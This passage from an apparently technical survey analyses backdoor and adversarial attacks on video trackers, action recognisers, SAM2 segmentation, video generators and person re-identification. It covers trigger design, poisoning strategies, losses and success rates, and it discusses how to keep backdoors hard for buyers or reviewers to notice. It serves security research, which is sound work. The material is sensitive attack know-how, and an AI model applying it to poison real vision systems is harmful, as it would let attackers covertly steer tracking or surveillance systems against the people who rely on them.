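A faint trigger creates a new difficulty. The piece of picture under it differs between template and search region, so the network may extract quite different features from the two triggers and fail to match them. Cheng adds a *contrastive loss*, which rewards a network for giving similar features to items that belong together and different features to items that don't:

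$$\mathcal{L}_{NCE} = -\log\frac{\exp\big(\pi(F_z^i)\cdot\pi(F_x^i)\big)}{\exp\big(\pi(F_z^i)\cdot\pi(F_x^j)\big)+\exp\big(\pi(F_z^i)\cdot\pi(F_x^i)\big)}.$$

Here $F_z^i$ and $F_x^i$ are the features of a template and a search region that both contain the trigger, and $F_x^j$ are the features of an unrelated search region without it. A small extra network $\pi$ converts the features to vectors, and the dot product measures how well two vectors agree. If the product is 2 for the triggered pair and 0 for the mismatched pair, the loss is about 0.13. If the values are swapped, it is about 2.13. Training therefore makes the vectors of the triggered template and search region more similar.

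A tracker trained only in this way would always search for the trigger once it was in the template, and would ignore the real target. Cheng prevents this with *single-trigger regularisation*, in which some training samples have the trigger in the template but not in the search region, and keep their correct labels. These samples train the tracker to follow the object unless the trigger is also in the search region.

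The complete loss adds one term for each of these three parts to the ordinary tracking loss. Two of every 20 training samples carry triggers: one sample has them in both crops, the other only in the template. The generator $g$ is trained jointly with the tracker, so the trigger and the backdoor adapt to each other.

Cheng retrained SiamRPN++ with one part removed at a time and tested each version on OTB100. In the table, AUC is measured against the real target and precision against the trigger. All values are percentages.

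| Version | AUC, clean video | AUC, trigger in template only | Precision on the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete TAT | 64.6 | 61.4 | 97.8 |
| Trained with the trigger in the search region only | 64.1 | 62.4 | 3.1 |
| No contrastive loss | 63.7 | 62.5 | 3.2 |
| No single-trigger regularisation | 63.7 | 38.0 | 99.9 |

The attack fails completely without a trigger in the training templates, as expected for a tracker that works by matching. The contrastive loss is equally important here, probably because the trigger is so faint. An attacker willing to use a more visible trigger might not need that loss.

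The regularisation lowers precision on the trigger by about two points but lets the attacker choose when the attack takes effect. Under FSBA, a trigger in the first frame ruins the tracking immediately, whereas a TAT tracker can start with a triggered template and follow its target almost normally until the trigger appears elsewhere in the scene.

### How well the trackers follow the trigger

The table compares the AUC, in per cent, of benign and backdoored trackers. The last two columns give the overlap with the trigger, instead of the real target, when both crops contain the trigger.

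| Test set | Tracker | Benign, clean | TAT, clean | TAT, trigger in template only | Benign, overlap with trigger | TAT, overlap with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTB100 | SiamRPN++ | 65.1 | 64.6 | 61.4 | 12.5 | 75.8 |
| | SiamFC++ | 66.5 | 66.2 | 58.9 | 23.7 | 56.1 |
| | STARK | 65.8 | 64.0 | 62.0 | 10.1 | 90.9 |
| LaSOT | SiamRPN++ | 50.1 | 49.4 | 47.0 | 23.3 | 71.7 |
| | SiamFC++ | 54.2 | 53.0 | 47.3 | 21.6 | 78.3 |
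| | STARK | 59.3 | 58.5 | 58.0 | 11.4 | 89.3 |

All three backdoored trackers follow the trigger, and none loses more than two points on clean video. FSBA lowered SiamRPN++'s score much more, so a buyer who checked the scores would find TAT much harder to notice than FSBA.

The benign trackers can overlap the trigger without responding to it. In SiamRPN++'s search region, a square target is about 64 pixels wide, the same as the trigger, and their centres are 40 pixels apart. A box that stays exactly on the target therefore has an overlap of roughly 0.2 with the trigger.

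SiamFC++ is an exception on OTB100, where its box is centred within 20 pixels of the trigger in 99.8 per cent of frames but the overlap is only 56.1. The false score map trains only the classification branch, and Cheng's loss for these samples has no term for the box, so the tracker learns where the trigger is but not how large a box to draw around it. That may explain the low overlap, although the same tracker draws a better box on LaSOT.

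These scores come from a test that favours the attacker. In every frame, the software pastes the trigger 40 pixels from the centre of the tracker's search region, so the trigger never falls outside it. Placing the trigger this way requires knowing the tracker's last output. Someone carrying a printed pattern through a real scene does not have that information and cannot be sure of keeping the pattern inside the region. The results show that the tracker follows the trigger instead of the target when both are in the region, which is a weaker result than leading the tracker along a planned route.

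### Winning against the window

Cheng also measured how far from the centre the trigger can be. SiamRPN++ combines its raw score $M$ with a window value $w$, which is 1 at the centre and falls towards the edges:

$$M' = 0.58\,M + 0.42\,w.$$

When the target is at the centre, the tracker picks the trigger instead if the trigger's raw score exceeds the target's by more than $0.724\,(1-w)$, where 0.724 is 0.42 / 0.58. Raw scores lie between 0 and 1. The table gives this required lead, calculated from Cheng's window values, and the OTB100 precision on the trigger.

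| Distance from centre | Window value | Required lead | Precision on the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 px | 0.728 | 0.20 | 97.8% |
| 50 px | 0.562 | 0.32 | 89.6% |
| 60 px | 0.396 | 0.44 | 74.4% |
| 70 px | 0.137 | 0.62 | 54.3% |
| 80 px | 0.062 | 0.68 | 40.2% |

At 80 pixels, the trigger needs a lead of 0.68 and still wins in two frames out of five. With the window off and the trigger placed at random, precision rises to 98.8 per cent. The network therefore recognises the trigger almost anywhere in the search region, and the window limits the attack.

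Once the box has moved to the trigger, however, the window helps the attacker, because the trigger is now at the centre and the penalty applies to the real target. Another of Cheng's tests suggests that this effect can last. With the trigger present in only the first 10 per cent of the frames, SiamRPN++'s success score on OTB100 fell by 56.6 points, to about eight. FSBA lowered the score by 55.4 points in the same comparison.

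This result also bears on whether a lasting failure comes from a corrupted template or a misplaced search region, which the FSBA experiments could not determine. A TAT template containing the trigger still finds the real target well in clean search regions, with an AUC of 61.4. If the tracker still stays lost for the remaining 90 per cent of the video, the target is probably no longer in the region it searches.

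### A printed trigger

In a physical trial, Cheng ran the backdoored SiamFC++ on a laptop with a camera. The tracker followed a person until a trigger printed on paper came into view, then moved its box to the paper and kept it there while the paper rotated, tilted and changed in size. When the paper disappeared, the tracker worked normally again.

This attack was only partly physical because Cheng printed the trigger for the search region but added the template's trigger in software, as in the digital tests. An attacker without access to the video feed would have to get a working pattern onto the target before the operator marks it, and the trial doesn't show that this is possible.

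A variant, TAT-EOT, applies random rotation, brightness changes, blur and noise to the triggered search regions during training. In Cheng's recordings with SiamRPN++, it works better than the original version under occlusion, motion blur and poor light. The evidence is a few selected frames, with no success rate for either version.

### Control through the training data alone

In the attack by Gu and colleagues, the attacker supplies only altered videos and annotations and does not control the training. The attacker tries to make the tracker's box the wrong size, send it along the wrong path, or both.

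Attackers can train a tracker to follow a trigger pattern in two ways. In the dirty-label version, they move the annotated box from the object to the pattern. In the clean-label version, they paste the pattern onto the object and leave the box where it is. In either case, moving or resizing the pattern in a test video should then move or resize the predicted box.

The attacker also chooses which frames to alter, either single frames from many different videos (random-frame poisoning) or every frame of selected videos (whole-video poisoning). The table shows how this choice affects the path of SiamRPN++'s box on OTB100. The columns are the movement that the attacker requests, and the entries are a *slope*, which behaves like a speed. It is close to zero when the attacker requests a fixed box and, if the attack works, rises with the requested movement.

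| Poisoned data | Boxes | Fixed | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (benign) | correct | 0.029 | 0.032 | 0.033 | 0.034 | 0.032 |
| Random frames | false | 0.009 | 0.077 | 0.161 | 0.217 | 0.260 |
| Random frames | correct | 0.016 | 0.046 | 0.051 | 0.050 | 0.048 |
| Whole videos | false | 0.008 | 0.078 | 0.171 | 0.235 | 0.288 |
| Whole videos | correct | 0.011 | 0.070 | 0.145 | 0.187 | 0.216 |

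When the attacker poisons random frames and leaves their boxes correct, the slope stays near 0.05 whether the requested slope is 0.1 or 0.4, so the attacker can disturb the path but not set it. Poisoning whole videos instead restores most of the control, with a slope of 0.216 for a request of 0.4. When the boxes are false, the choice of frames makes little difference.

A possible explanation is that trackers train on pairs of frames from the same video. If an attacker poisons a random tenth of all frames, both frames carry the pattern in about 1 per cent of pairs (0.1 × 0.1), and only one carries it in another 18 per cent. If the attacker instead poisons every frame in a tenth of the videos, both frames carry it in about 10 per cent of pairs, and no pair has it in only one frame.

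With correct boxes, matching the pattern helps the tracker only when both frames contain it, and poisoning whole videos supplies ten times as many such pairs as poisoning random frames. With false boxes, a single altered search region is enough to teach the tracker to prefer the pattern, because the label is placed on it. TAT's failure without a trigger in the training templates fits this explanation. Gu and colleagues' results don't test it directly, and SiamFC++ is less sensitive to the choice of frames. On OTB100, with correct boxes and a requested slope of 0.4, SiamFC++ reaches 0.153 when random frames are poisoned and 0.326 when whole videos are.

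### Changing the size of the box

Gu and colleagues report size as a ratio that is close to 1 for a benign tracker and higher for larger boxes. The table lists this ratio for requested values of 0.90 (shrink) and 1.10 (expand).

| Poisoned data | Boxes | SiamFC++ on GOT-10k, 0.90 | SiamFC++ on GOT-10k, 1.10 | SiamRPN++ on OTB100, 0.90 | SiamRPN++ on OTB100, 1.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (benign) | correct | 1.051 | 1.071 | 0.994 | 1.105 |
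| Random frames | false | 0.743 | 1.544 | 0.864 | 1.338 |
| Random frames | correct | 1.002 | 1.351 | 0.949 | 1.322 |
| Whole videos | false | 0.732 | 1.781 | 0.863 | 1.291 |
| Whole videos | correct | 0.728 | 1.733 | 0.864 | 1.502 |

Random frames with correct boxes have the weakest effect in three of the four columns, and when the attacker wants a smaller box, the box stays close to its benign size. In the fourth column, expansion on SiamRPN++, whole videos with false boxes have a slightly weaker effect. Whole videos with correct boxes have the strongest effect in two columns and nearly the strongest in the other two. This is the study's most useful result for an attacker, because the method needs no false boxes.

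The attacker controls the direction of the size change more reliably than its amount, which is often much larger than requested. After whole-video poisoning, a requested ratio of 1.10 gives a ratio of more than 1.7 on SiamFC++. The error may build up from frame to frame, because each box sets the scale of the next search region.

Changing the box's size and path together is harder for an attacker to do with SiamRPN++ than with SiamFC++. Gu and colleagues measure overlap in these tests, apparently with the box the attacker wants, since benign trackers score low. On OTB100, clean-label poisoning of whole videos with an expanding, moving box raises SiamFC++'s overlap from 0.324 for the benign model to 0.779, but SiamRPN++'s only from 0.300 to 0.430. Clean-label poisoning of random frames with a shrinking, moving box raises SiamRPN++'s overlap from 0.109 to 0.118.

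Both trackers in these tests are Siamese. In BadTrack, false boxes had no effect on OSTrack, the one-stream transformer tracker, so Gu and colleagues' dirty-label version may not work on that design either. Their clean-label version uses no false boxes, but it relies on a match between the template and the search region, which OSTrack might learn differently.

### TSBA and other kinds of tracker

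In TSBA, Zhang and colleagues address this gap in coverage by adding triggers in two stages, to the object and to a selected part of the background. BadTrack and the attack by Gu and colleagues each use only one of these positions. Zhang and colleagues also optimise the triggers instead of choosing a fixed pattern. The objective includes a contrastive loss and a total variation loss. The latter penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, which makes the pattern smoother and less conspicuous.

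In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues claim that TSBA significantly degrades trackers based on Siamese networks, transformers and temporal information, and that it outperforms existing methods. They list "targeted attack" as a keyword, but an untargeted attack also degrades performance, because any wrong box lowers the score. The claim supports TSBA as a way to break more kinds of tracker without access to their training. Evidence of steering would require comparing the tracker's box with the place the attacker chose, as Cheng and Gu and colleagues do.

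### Steering a tracker that has no backdoor

An attacker can also steer a tracker that nobody has tampered with. *Temporally-Transferable Perturbations* uses the template to compute a faint noise pattern for each of 12 directions, taking 8 milliseconds per pattern. It then adds to every search region the pattern whose direction best matches the desired path. On OTB100, SiamRPN++'s box stayed within 20 pixels of the desired path in an average of 53.7 per cent of frames when that path was a straight diagonal, and 45.6 per cent when it was the target's own path shifted by 80 pixels each way. TAT scored higher, at 97.8 per cent, but its trigger moves with the search region, whereas these paths were set in advance. Li, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple and Strong Baseline for Universal Targeted Attacks*, came closer to TAT. They added a translucent pattern to the template and a small patch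 to the search region, so that SiamFC++ followed the patch. The same pattern and patch work on any video and, in their tests, on several other Siamese trackers.

A backdoor is therefore not necessary for steering, and its advantages over a universal patch are fairly limited. Li, Shi and colleagues need full access to a trained tracker to find their patterns, and how well those patterns work on another tracker depends on how similar it is. The noise in *Temporally-Transferable Perturbations*, for example, barely affected SiamFC in untargeted tests. A poison-only attacker can choose the pattern before the victim's model exists and needs no copy of it, but has to get altered videos into the training set. Removing a backdoor protects the victim against only one of these attacks, because a clean tracker still follows a patch that someone has optimised against it.

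## 2023 to 2026: triggers that exist only across frames

An attacker can hide a trigger in the way frames change over time, whereas a printed patch is visible to anyone who pauses the video on the right frame. Bhalerao and colleagues did this in 2019 by making the brightness of the whole picture rise and fall. In 2023 two groups applied the idea to action recognition models. In January Hammoud and colleagues trained models to respond to a lag in the video. In August Xi Li, Songhe Wang and colleagues spread a very faint trigger over a whole clip in *Temporal-Distributed Backdoor Attack against Video Based Action Recognition*. Both attacks usually succeeded in well over 90 per cent of attempts. Nobody seems to have published anything comparable for video object detectors or SAM2.

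### The same trigger in every frame, or a changing one

Hammoud and colleagues made two versions of each of five triggers designed for images. The static version is the same in every frame, and the dynamic version changes from frame to frame. All of these attacks are training-controlled and dirty-label. The UCF-101 results are all above 99 per cent, which leaves little room to compare the versions, so the table gives attack success in per cent on HMDB-51 and on Kinetics-Sounds, a set of actions that a model can also recognise from sound.

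| Trigger | What changes in the dynamic version | HMDB-51, static | HMDB-51, dynamic | Kinetics-Sounds, static | Kinetics-Sounds, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | position of the patch | 98.89 | 99.54 | 99.09 | 99.74 |
| Blend (faint overlay) | noise pattern | 86.73 | 95.95 | 97.54 | 95.79 |
| SIG (sine-wave stripes) | width of the stripes | 99.80 | 100.00 | 99.87 | 100.00 |
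| WaNet (slight warping) | direction of the warp | 99.61 | 99.80 | 99.09 | 99.61 |
| FTrojan (altered image frequencies) | choice of frequencies | 97.52 | 98.69 | 97.86 | 95.27 |

Hammoud and colleagues conclude that the dynamic version almost always improves both attack success and accuracy on clean video. Their results support only the claim about attack success. Success rose in 11 of 15 comparisons across the three datasets and fell in three, though only Blend on HMDB-51 gained more than about one point. Clean accuracy fell in eight comparisons and rose in five.

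A changing trigger of this kind is still not temporal, because each frame carries a complete patch or noise pattern that a model processing only that frame could respond to.

### Lag, blur and compression glitches

The same group then tried three faults that occur in ordinary video, because a person checking the data would probably overlook them. The table gives attack success in per cent.

| Trigger | UCF-101 | HMDB-51 | Kinetics-Sounds |
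|---|---|---|---|
| Frame lag | 97.20 | 98.76 | 98.19 |
| Compression glitch | 99.87 | 99.22 | 98.51 |
| Motion blur | 99.92 | 97.52 | 99.22 |

Clean accuracy never fell more than 1.6 points below that of a benign model. All three triggers also worked on two other networks, SlowFast and TSM, with success rates between 97.96 and 99.97 per cent on UCF-101.

Blur and compression glitches leave marks within individual frames, but lag can leave each frame looking normal and change only when it appears. Hammoud and colleagues used a lag of two frames on UCF-101 and three on the other datasets. TSM learned to detect it even though its filters work on single images, because the network also passes information between neighbouring frames.

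An attacker who uses natural faults as triggers risks exposing the backdoor, because a slow connection or a shaky camera may set it off by accident. A user might then notice that stuttering videos keep getting the same label. Accuracy on a clean benchmark does not measure how often the backdoor would go off by accident.

### How clip sampling can remove a trigger

Video classification software typically averages the model's scores over several short clips, each cropped in several places, so a trigger in one frame or one corner may have little effect on the final score.

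In a made-up example, a video has 250 frames and the attacker puts a patch in the top right corner of one of them. The software takes ten evenly spaced clips of 32 consecutive frames and crops each on the left, in the middle and on the right, which gives 30 views. Each frame falls into one or two of the clips, and only the right-hand crop includes the corner. At most two views therefore contain the trigger, and the true action scores highest in the rest.

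This obstacle does not affect the high success rates above, because in their main tests Hammoud and colleagues added the trigger to every frame of a clip after sampling it. They point out that an attacker who trained the model knows how the software samples and can submit a video of the right length and size, such as 32 frames of 224 × 224 pixels, so that the software leaves nothing out. A system that requires longer videos would block this.

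For that case, they recommend training with a weaker trigger. They trained models on 32-frame clips in which 1, 8, 16, 32 or a random number of frames carried the trigger, then varied the number again at test time. The model trained with one triggered frame per clip did best across the tests, probably because it had learned to respond to a single triggered frame. This method suits a patch better than a lag, because a lag needs at least two frames to exist.

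A clean soundtrack can weaken a visual trigger in much the same way. On Kinetics-Sounds, Hammoud and colleagues combined a video model with an audio model, each with its own backdoor. The audio triggers were a quiet 800 Hz tone and a band of noise between 5 and 6 kHz. When the system added up the scores from the two models' separate predictions, a trigger in the picture alone succeeded only 63 to 75 per cent of the time. That rose to at least 98 per cent when a single classifier used the features of both models. With triggers in both picture and sound, the success rate exceeded 99 per cent in either design.

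### A trigger added to frequencies instead of pixels

Li, Wang and colleagues assume a weaker attacker, who supplies falsely labelled videos and does not know the victim's network. They argue that defences designed for images can find earlier triggers because those triggers sit in each frame independently. Their method works in three steps.

1. The attacker rewrites the video as a weighted sum of $N$ fixed basis videos $b_n$, with weights $r_n$. In the main experiments the basis consists of waves in time, height and width, and the weights are the coefficients of a discrete Fourier transform.
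2. The attacker adds the same amount $\delta$ to the weights in a chosen set $\mathcal{I}$.
3. The attacker adds the waves up again to get pixels. The results are complex numbers, so a function $\Pi$ turns them into a valid video by taking the magnitude of each one and clipping the grey levels to the range 0 to 255.

In one line, the triggered version of a video $v$ is

$$\tilde{v} = \Pi\left(\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}\big(r_n + \delta\,\mathbf{1}[n\in\mathcal{I}]\big)\,b_n\right),$$

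where $\mathbf{1}[n\in\mathcal{I}]$ is 1 for the chosen weights and 0 for the rest.

A single pixel can show why a trigger spread across frames can be hard to see but easy to learn. Suppose the pixel has grey level 100 in eight consecutive frames, and the attacker adds a cosine of amplitude 2 that completes two cycles over those frames.

| Frame | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
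| Clean | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Added | +2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | +2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Triggered | 102 | 100 | 98 | 100 | 102 | 100 | 98 | 100 |

The Fourier coefficient for two cycles is the sum of the eight values after they are multiplied by 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, −1 and 0, respectively. For the clean pixel it is 100 − 100 + 100 − 100 = 0, and for the triggered one it is 102 − 98 + 102 − 98 = 8. The trigger changes the pixel by at most 2 levels in any frame, but it changes the coefficient by 8 because the multipliers give the small changes the same sign, so they add up.

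Now suppose the model receives only every second frame. If it gets frames 0, 2, 4 and 6, the pixel values are 102, 98, 102 and 98, and the matching coefficient is still 8. If it gets frames 1, 3, 5 and 7, the pixel value is 100 in all four frames and the trigger is gone. A slower cosine, with one cycle in eight frames, survives in either case, but its coefficient is 4 instead of 8 because only half the frames contribute.

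In the actual attack, a clip has 32 frames of 224 × 224 pixels, or about 1.6 million values per colour channel. Li, Wang and colleagues add 50,000 to each of 6,250 coefficients, one for every combination of ten temporal, 25 horizontal and 25 vertical frequencies. The inverse transform divides by the number of values, so each changed coefficient adds a wave of only about 0.03 grey levels. Together, these waves change a typical pixel by roughly 2 grey levels.

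### How well it works

The attacker adds the trigger to 20 per cent of the training videos in each class and labels them as the target class. Li, Wang and colleagues tested four convolutional networks on UCF-101, HMDB-51 and 50 signs from a Greek sign language dataset. In the table, "accuracy" is the share of clean clips that the model classifies correctly, first without and then with the backdoor. All values are percentages.

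| Model | UCF-101, accuracy | UCF-101, success | HMDB-51, accuracy | HMDB-51, success | Signs, accuracy | Signs, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlowFast | 84.5 → 81.0 | 97.9 | 60.6 → 59.8 | 97.6 | 95.3 → 89.6 | 99.9 |
| R(2+1)D | 77.4 → 69.9 | 99.4 | 53.6 → 53.0 | 99.6 | 95.6 → 91.1 | 100.0 |
| S3D | 90.6 → 90.3 | 96.9 | 69.3 → 67.5 | 90.4 | 95.4 → 93.8 | 100.0 |
| I3D | 89.0 → 87.5 | 97.3 | 66.6 → 59.0 | 85.0 | 94.2 → 92.2 | 99.5 |

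The attack works on all 12 combinations, but it lowers clean accuracy more than Hammoud and colleagues' triggers did. In three of them, the loss exceeds five points. TimeSformer, a transformer, was just as vulnerable on UCF-101, where the attack succeeded 97.8 per cent of the time.

The attack also worked with other bases, including wavelets, which are short pulses instead of endless waves. Li, Wang and colleagues define each wavelet to span two neighbouring frames, so the ten temporal positions they altered affect only ten of the 32 frames. This version still succeeded 99.7 per cent of the time with SlowFast on UCF-101, so the trigger does not need to span the whole clip to work.

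They measured visibility with the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the average pixel change with the largest possible change and is higher for fainter changes. The Fourier trigger averaged 42.9 decibels, equivalent to a change of about 1.8 grey levels. In the small window where each trigger was most conspicuous, it scored 41.6, compared with 36.3 for a white square and 34.3 for WaNet's warping. FTrojan, which alters each frame separately, was even fainter at 47.4, so an attacker doesn't need the time dimension to make a trigger faint. People may also notice flicker that this ratio doesn't capture.

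The false labels would be much easier to spot than the trigger. UCF-101 has 101 classes of similar size, so if a fifth of every class is relabelled as the target class, the target class contains about 20 mislabelled videos for each genuine one. Anyone who opened a few videos in that class would see the wrong action. With only 5 per cent of the data poisoned, the attack still succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time on SlowFast and R(2+1)D. With 1 per cent, it reached about 80 per cent on R(2+1)D and largely failed on the other three networks.

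### Does the model really respond to time?

Li, Wang and colleagues ran one test of whether the trigger still works after frame sampling. In their main experiments, they assume that the attacker knows how the victim samples frames and adds the trigger after sampling. For this test, they added the trigger to 32-frame videos and then reduced the videos to 16 frames. The attack success rate against S3D on UCF-101 was 96.36 per cent, almost the same as without the reduction.

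This result is encouraging for an attacker, but the test was easy because the model also trained on the reduced videos and so learned whatever remained of the trigger after sampling. The attack would be harder if the victim took clips from a long video at unpredictable points and speeds, because the training and test clips may then contain different remnants of the trigger.

There is also a simpler explanation for the trigger's resilience. The attacker alters every combination of ten temporal frequencies with the same 625 spatial ones, so the added signal splits into two factors:

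$$p(t,x,y) = \frac{\delta}{N}\,A(t)\,S(x,y).$$

$S$ is a fixed spatial pattern, and $A$ is a number that depends only on the frame $t$. Both are complex-valued, so each frame contains a mixture of the same two faint patterns in changing proportions. A model could learn to recognise those patterns in single frames and ignore their timing. The formula also concentrates the patterns at the two ends of the clip, because ten neighbouring temporal frequencies with equal weights reinforce each other at the start and, since the waves repeat, at the end. In a 32-frame clip, about 90 per cent of the added energy falls in the first three frames and the last two.

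An effect that Li, Wang and colleagues call *collateral damage* partly fits this explanation. They triggered test videos at temporal frequencies not used in training, while keeping the spatial frequencies the same. Lower temporal frequencies still activated the backdoor in all four convolutional networks. Higher ones still worked on R(2+1)D but soon failed on SlowFast, so SlowFast must be somewhat sensitive to timing. Li, Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to the clipping of grey levels, which slightly disturbs all the coefficients and may teach the model to respond to those disturbances as well.

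Shuffling the frames of a triggered video would help decide between the explanations. If the backdoor still activated, it would not depend on frame order. Anyone who repeats the experiment will also have to resolve a discrepancy in the settings. The published temporal frequencies are numbered 35 to 44, but a 32-frame clip only has frequencies 0 to 31.

### Detectors that process one frame at a time

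Many video systems run an image detector on each frame and leave everything that involves time to a later step. A purely temporal trigger cannot activate a backdoor in such a detector $f$, because the output $f(x_t)$ depends only on the current frame $x_t$. When a video lags, the detector returns the same boxes for a given frame as it would without the lag. The lag may confuse the tracker that links those boxes, but it would do so with a clean detector too.

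The faint patterns in the Fourier attack could in principle activate a backdoor in an image detector, because each frame contains some of them. But the detector would have to learn them as a pattern in a still image, so for that detector they would be an ordinary static trigger.

A backdoor can be tested on video without having a trigger that exists only across frames. In *Dangerous Cloak*, Al-Sarawi, Nepal and colleagues (2022) trained four image detectors to overlook a person wearing a certain T-shirt, and tested them on 19 videos with about 11,800 frames, which they filmed themselves. They report that the attack withstands movement and changes of distance, angle and lighting. The trigger in those tests is the shirt, which is in the picture throughout, and the attack has to work despite movement.

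Later work on detectors has kept to still images. *DETOUR* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) uses a coffee mug as the trigger and trains the detector on pictures of it from several angles, in several sizes and at many positions. This should help in video, where the mug's appearance changes as the camera moves, but the paper too defines the attack on one image at a time. Its overview of earlier attacks on detectors includes AnywhereDoor and Detector Collapse. Zhang and colleagues list these two under video object detection in their paper on SAM2, but both attack image detectors.

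Some detectors combine information from neighbouring frames, for example to find an object that is blurred in the current one, so a lag or a particular movement could serve as a trigger. No one appears to have published such an attack. Attack success rates on action classifiers are a poor guide to how well it would work, because a classifier gives one answer per clip, while a detector has to place a box around each object in every frame.

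### Promptable segmentation

BadVSFM, the attack on SAM2 by Zhang and colleagues, uses triggers that are complete in every frame. It does not use a trigger made of motion, although SAM2 might seem a natural target for one because it keeps a memory of earlier frames.

They used a special training method because the usual one failed. When they poisoned 5 per cent of the data with BadNets' patch, SAM2 returned an empty mask in 3.5 per cent of triggered DAVIS frames after a point prompt, compared with 2.1 per cent for a clean model. The attack never worked after a box or mask prompt. They found that triggered and clean examples mostly changed the image encoder's weights in similar directions during training, so the encoder never learned to tell them apart.

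BadVSFM forces the separation in the first of its two stages, before it trains the mask decoder. In that stage, the encoder $f$ learns to minimise

$$\frac{1}{|D_t|}\sum_{x\in D_t}\|f(x)-f'(x^*)\|^2+\frac{1}{|D_c|}\sum_{x\in D_c}\|f(x)-f'(x)\|^2,$$

where $f'$ is the encoder of a clean model, $D_t$ and $D_c$ are the triggered and clean frames, and $x^*$ is an image of the attacker's choice. The left-hand term gives all triggered frames the features of that image, and the right-hand one keeps the features of clean frames as they were. When Zhang and colleagues left out this stage, success after a point prompt fell from 93.0 to 3.9 per cent.

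*Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) reports a success rate of at least 90.8 per cent against SAM, SAM2's predecessor for still images, but with an optimised trigger and on a different dataset. So the failure of the plain attack doesn't prove that video models are harder to backdoor than image models.

Making an object disappear is easier than replacing its mask with a chosen shape. When the target was a circle in the middle of the picture, the output overlapped it by an average of only 42.0 per cent after a point prompt and 14.7 per cent after a mask prompt. On clean video from DAVIS, the backdoored model's combined score for region and outline was 0.377 with point prompts and 0.586 with box prompts, against 0.526 and 0.729 for a clean SAM2, a drop that a user comparing the two models would notice. Zhang and colleagues describe clean performance as largely preserved, but this is true only in comparison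 with the plain BadNets attack.

In this work, motion only weakens the attack. Adding simulated motion blur to the trigger patch cut the success rate from 91.8 to 73.8 per cent with point prompts and from 93.1 to 63.0 per cent with box prompts.

The design of BadVSFM also limits it to triggers within single frames. SAM2's image encoder processes each frame separately, and only the memory combines information across frames. BadVSFM trains only the encoder and the mask decoder, leaving the memory unchanged. To make SAM2 respond to a gesture or a change of speed, an attacker would probably have to alter the memory, and no one has published results on whether that would work.

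### Related attacks on video generators

Two attacks from 2026 come closer to using time, though both target models that generate video. In *BadAction* (2026), the trigger is a short sequence of control inputs to a model that generates video in response to a user's actions. In some training examples, the attacker replaces part of the input sequence with the trigger and freezes the video from that point on. After training, the model responds normally to the user's inputs until it receives the trigger, then produces a still picture. The trigger is temporal, but it is in the controls rather than the images.

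*BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) attacks a model that predicts the next four frames of a driving scene from the last four. The trigger is an oncoming delivery rider in yellow, who grows and shifts position from frame to frame as a real one would. In the poisoned examples, the rider appears in the four input frames but is missing from the four the model must predict. With 5 per cent of the training data poisoned and the rider in all four input frames, the model left him out of its prediction in 92.5 per cent of tests. In 86.2 per cent, the path-planning module also kept the car driving when it should have slowed or stopped. The rider is visible in each input frame, so a single image might be enough to identify the trigger, but the harm comes from the predicted motion.

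## 2022 to 2026: backdoors in person and vehicle re-identification

A re-identification (re-ID) system searches stored camera images for a particular person or vehicle. An attacker may want the system to miss other images of them (*evasion*, an untargeted attack) or to return images of another person of their choosing (*impersonation*, a targeted attack).

Two backdoor attacks on person re-ID attempt both evasion and impersonation. The 2022 attack uses an invisible code in the image file as its trigger, and the 2024 attack uses a purple shoulder bag. The evidence for evasion is fairly good, at least for the invisible code, but the evidence for impersonation is weaker than the reported success rates suggest. Nobody appears to have published a backdoor attack on vehicle re-ID.

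### How a re-ID system learns and searches

The training set contains pictures of several hundred people, each with an identity number. Training often combines two losses. One treats every identity as a class, as in an image classifier. The other, the *triplet loss*, compares an image $a$ with another image $p$ of the same person and an image $n$ of someone else:

$$\max\big(0,\; d(a,p) - d(a,n) + m\big).$$

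Here $d$ is the distance between two embeddings and $m$ is a margin. If the same person is at distance 0.5, the other person is at 0.6, and the margin is 0.3, the loss is 0.2. The loss reaches zero once the other person is at least 0.3 further away than the same person.

After training, the system no longer uses the classes. It ranks a *gallery* of stored images by how close their embeddings are to that of a *query* image, as *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026) describes. The people in the query and gallery were not in the training set. The benchmark Market-1501, for example, has 751 people for training and 750 others for testing.

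*Rank-1 accuracy* is the share of queries for which the first result shows the right person, and *rank-10 accuracy* is the share for which at least one of the first ten results does. *Mean average precision* (mAP) takes all the correct images into account. For each correct image, it computes the share of results up to and including that image that are correct. It then averages these shares for each query, and averages the query scores over all queries. In the following example, the gallery holds two correct images for each query.

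| Query | Positions of the correct images | First result correct? | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 4 | yes | (1/1 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.75 |
| B | 2 and 5 | no | (1/2 + 2/5) / 2 = 0.45 |

Rank-1 accuracy is 50 per cent, rank-10 accuracy is 100 per cent and mAP is 0.60.

### Why a fixed target class is not enough

The nearest equivalent of BadNets in re-ID would be to stamp a trigger on training pictures of many people and label them all as one training identity, say person 17. The trained model might then place every stamped image near person 17 in feature space. But person 17 is not in the gallery that the victim searches, so the attacker can't use this to impersonate anyone there. The attack may still work for evasion, because the trigger moves the attacker's stamped image away from their other pictures.

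Relabelling is also easy to notice, because re-ID datasets have only about a dozen images per person. If 751 people had 12 images each, relabelling a tenth of the data as person 17 would give that person about 900 extra images.

Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack With Dynamic Triggers Against Person Re-Identification*, object that earlier backdoors in face recognition also treated the task as classification. Some later work still does, including *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025), which reports that 99.19 per cent of images with a single trigger were assigned to the target class. That measure suits a system with a fixed list of people, but it can't show whether an attacker could impersonate someone who wasn't in the training data.

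### A trigger made from a picture of the target

Sun and colleagues call their alternative the *all-to-unknown* setting, in which the target can be anyone, including a person absent from the training data. They released a first version of their attack, DT-IBA, under the same title in November 2022. The attack is poison-only and dirty-label, and the altered images carry false identity numbers.

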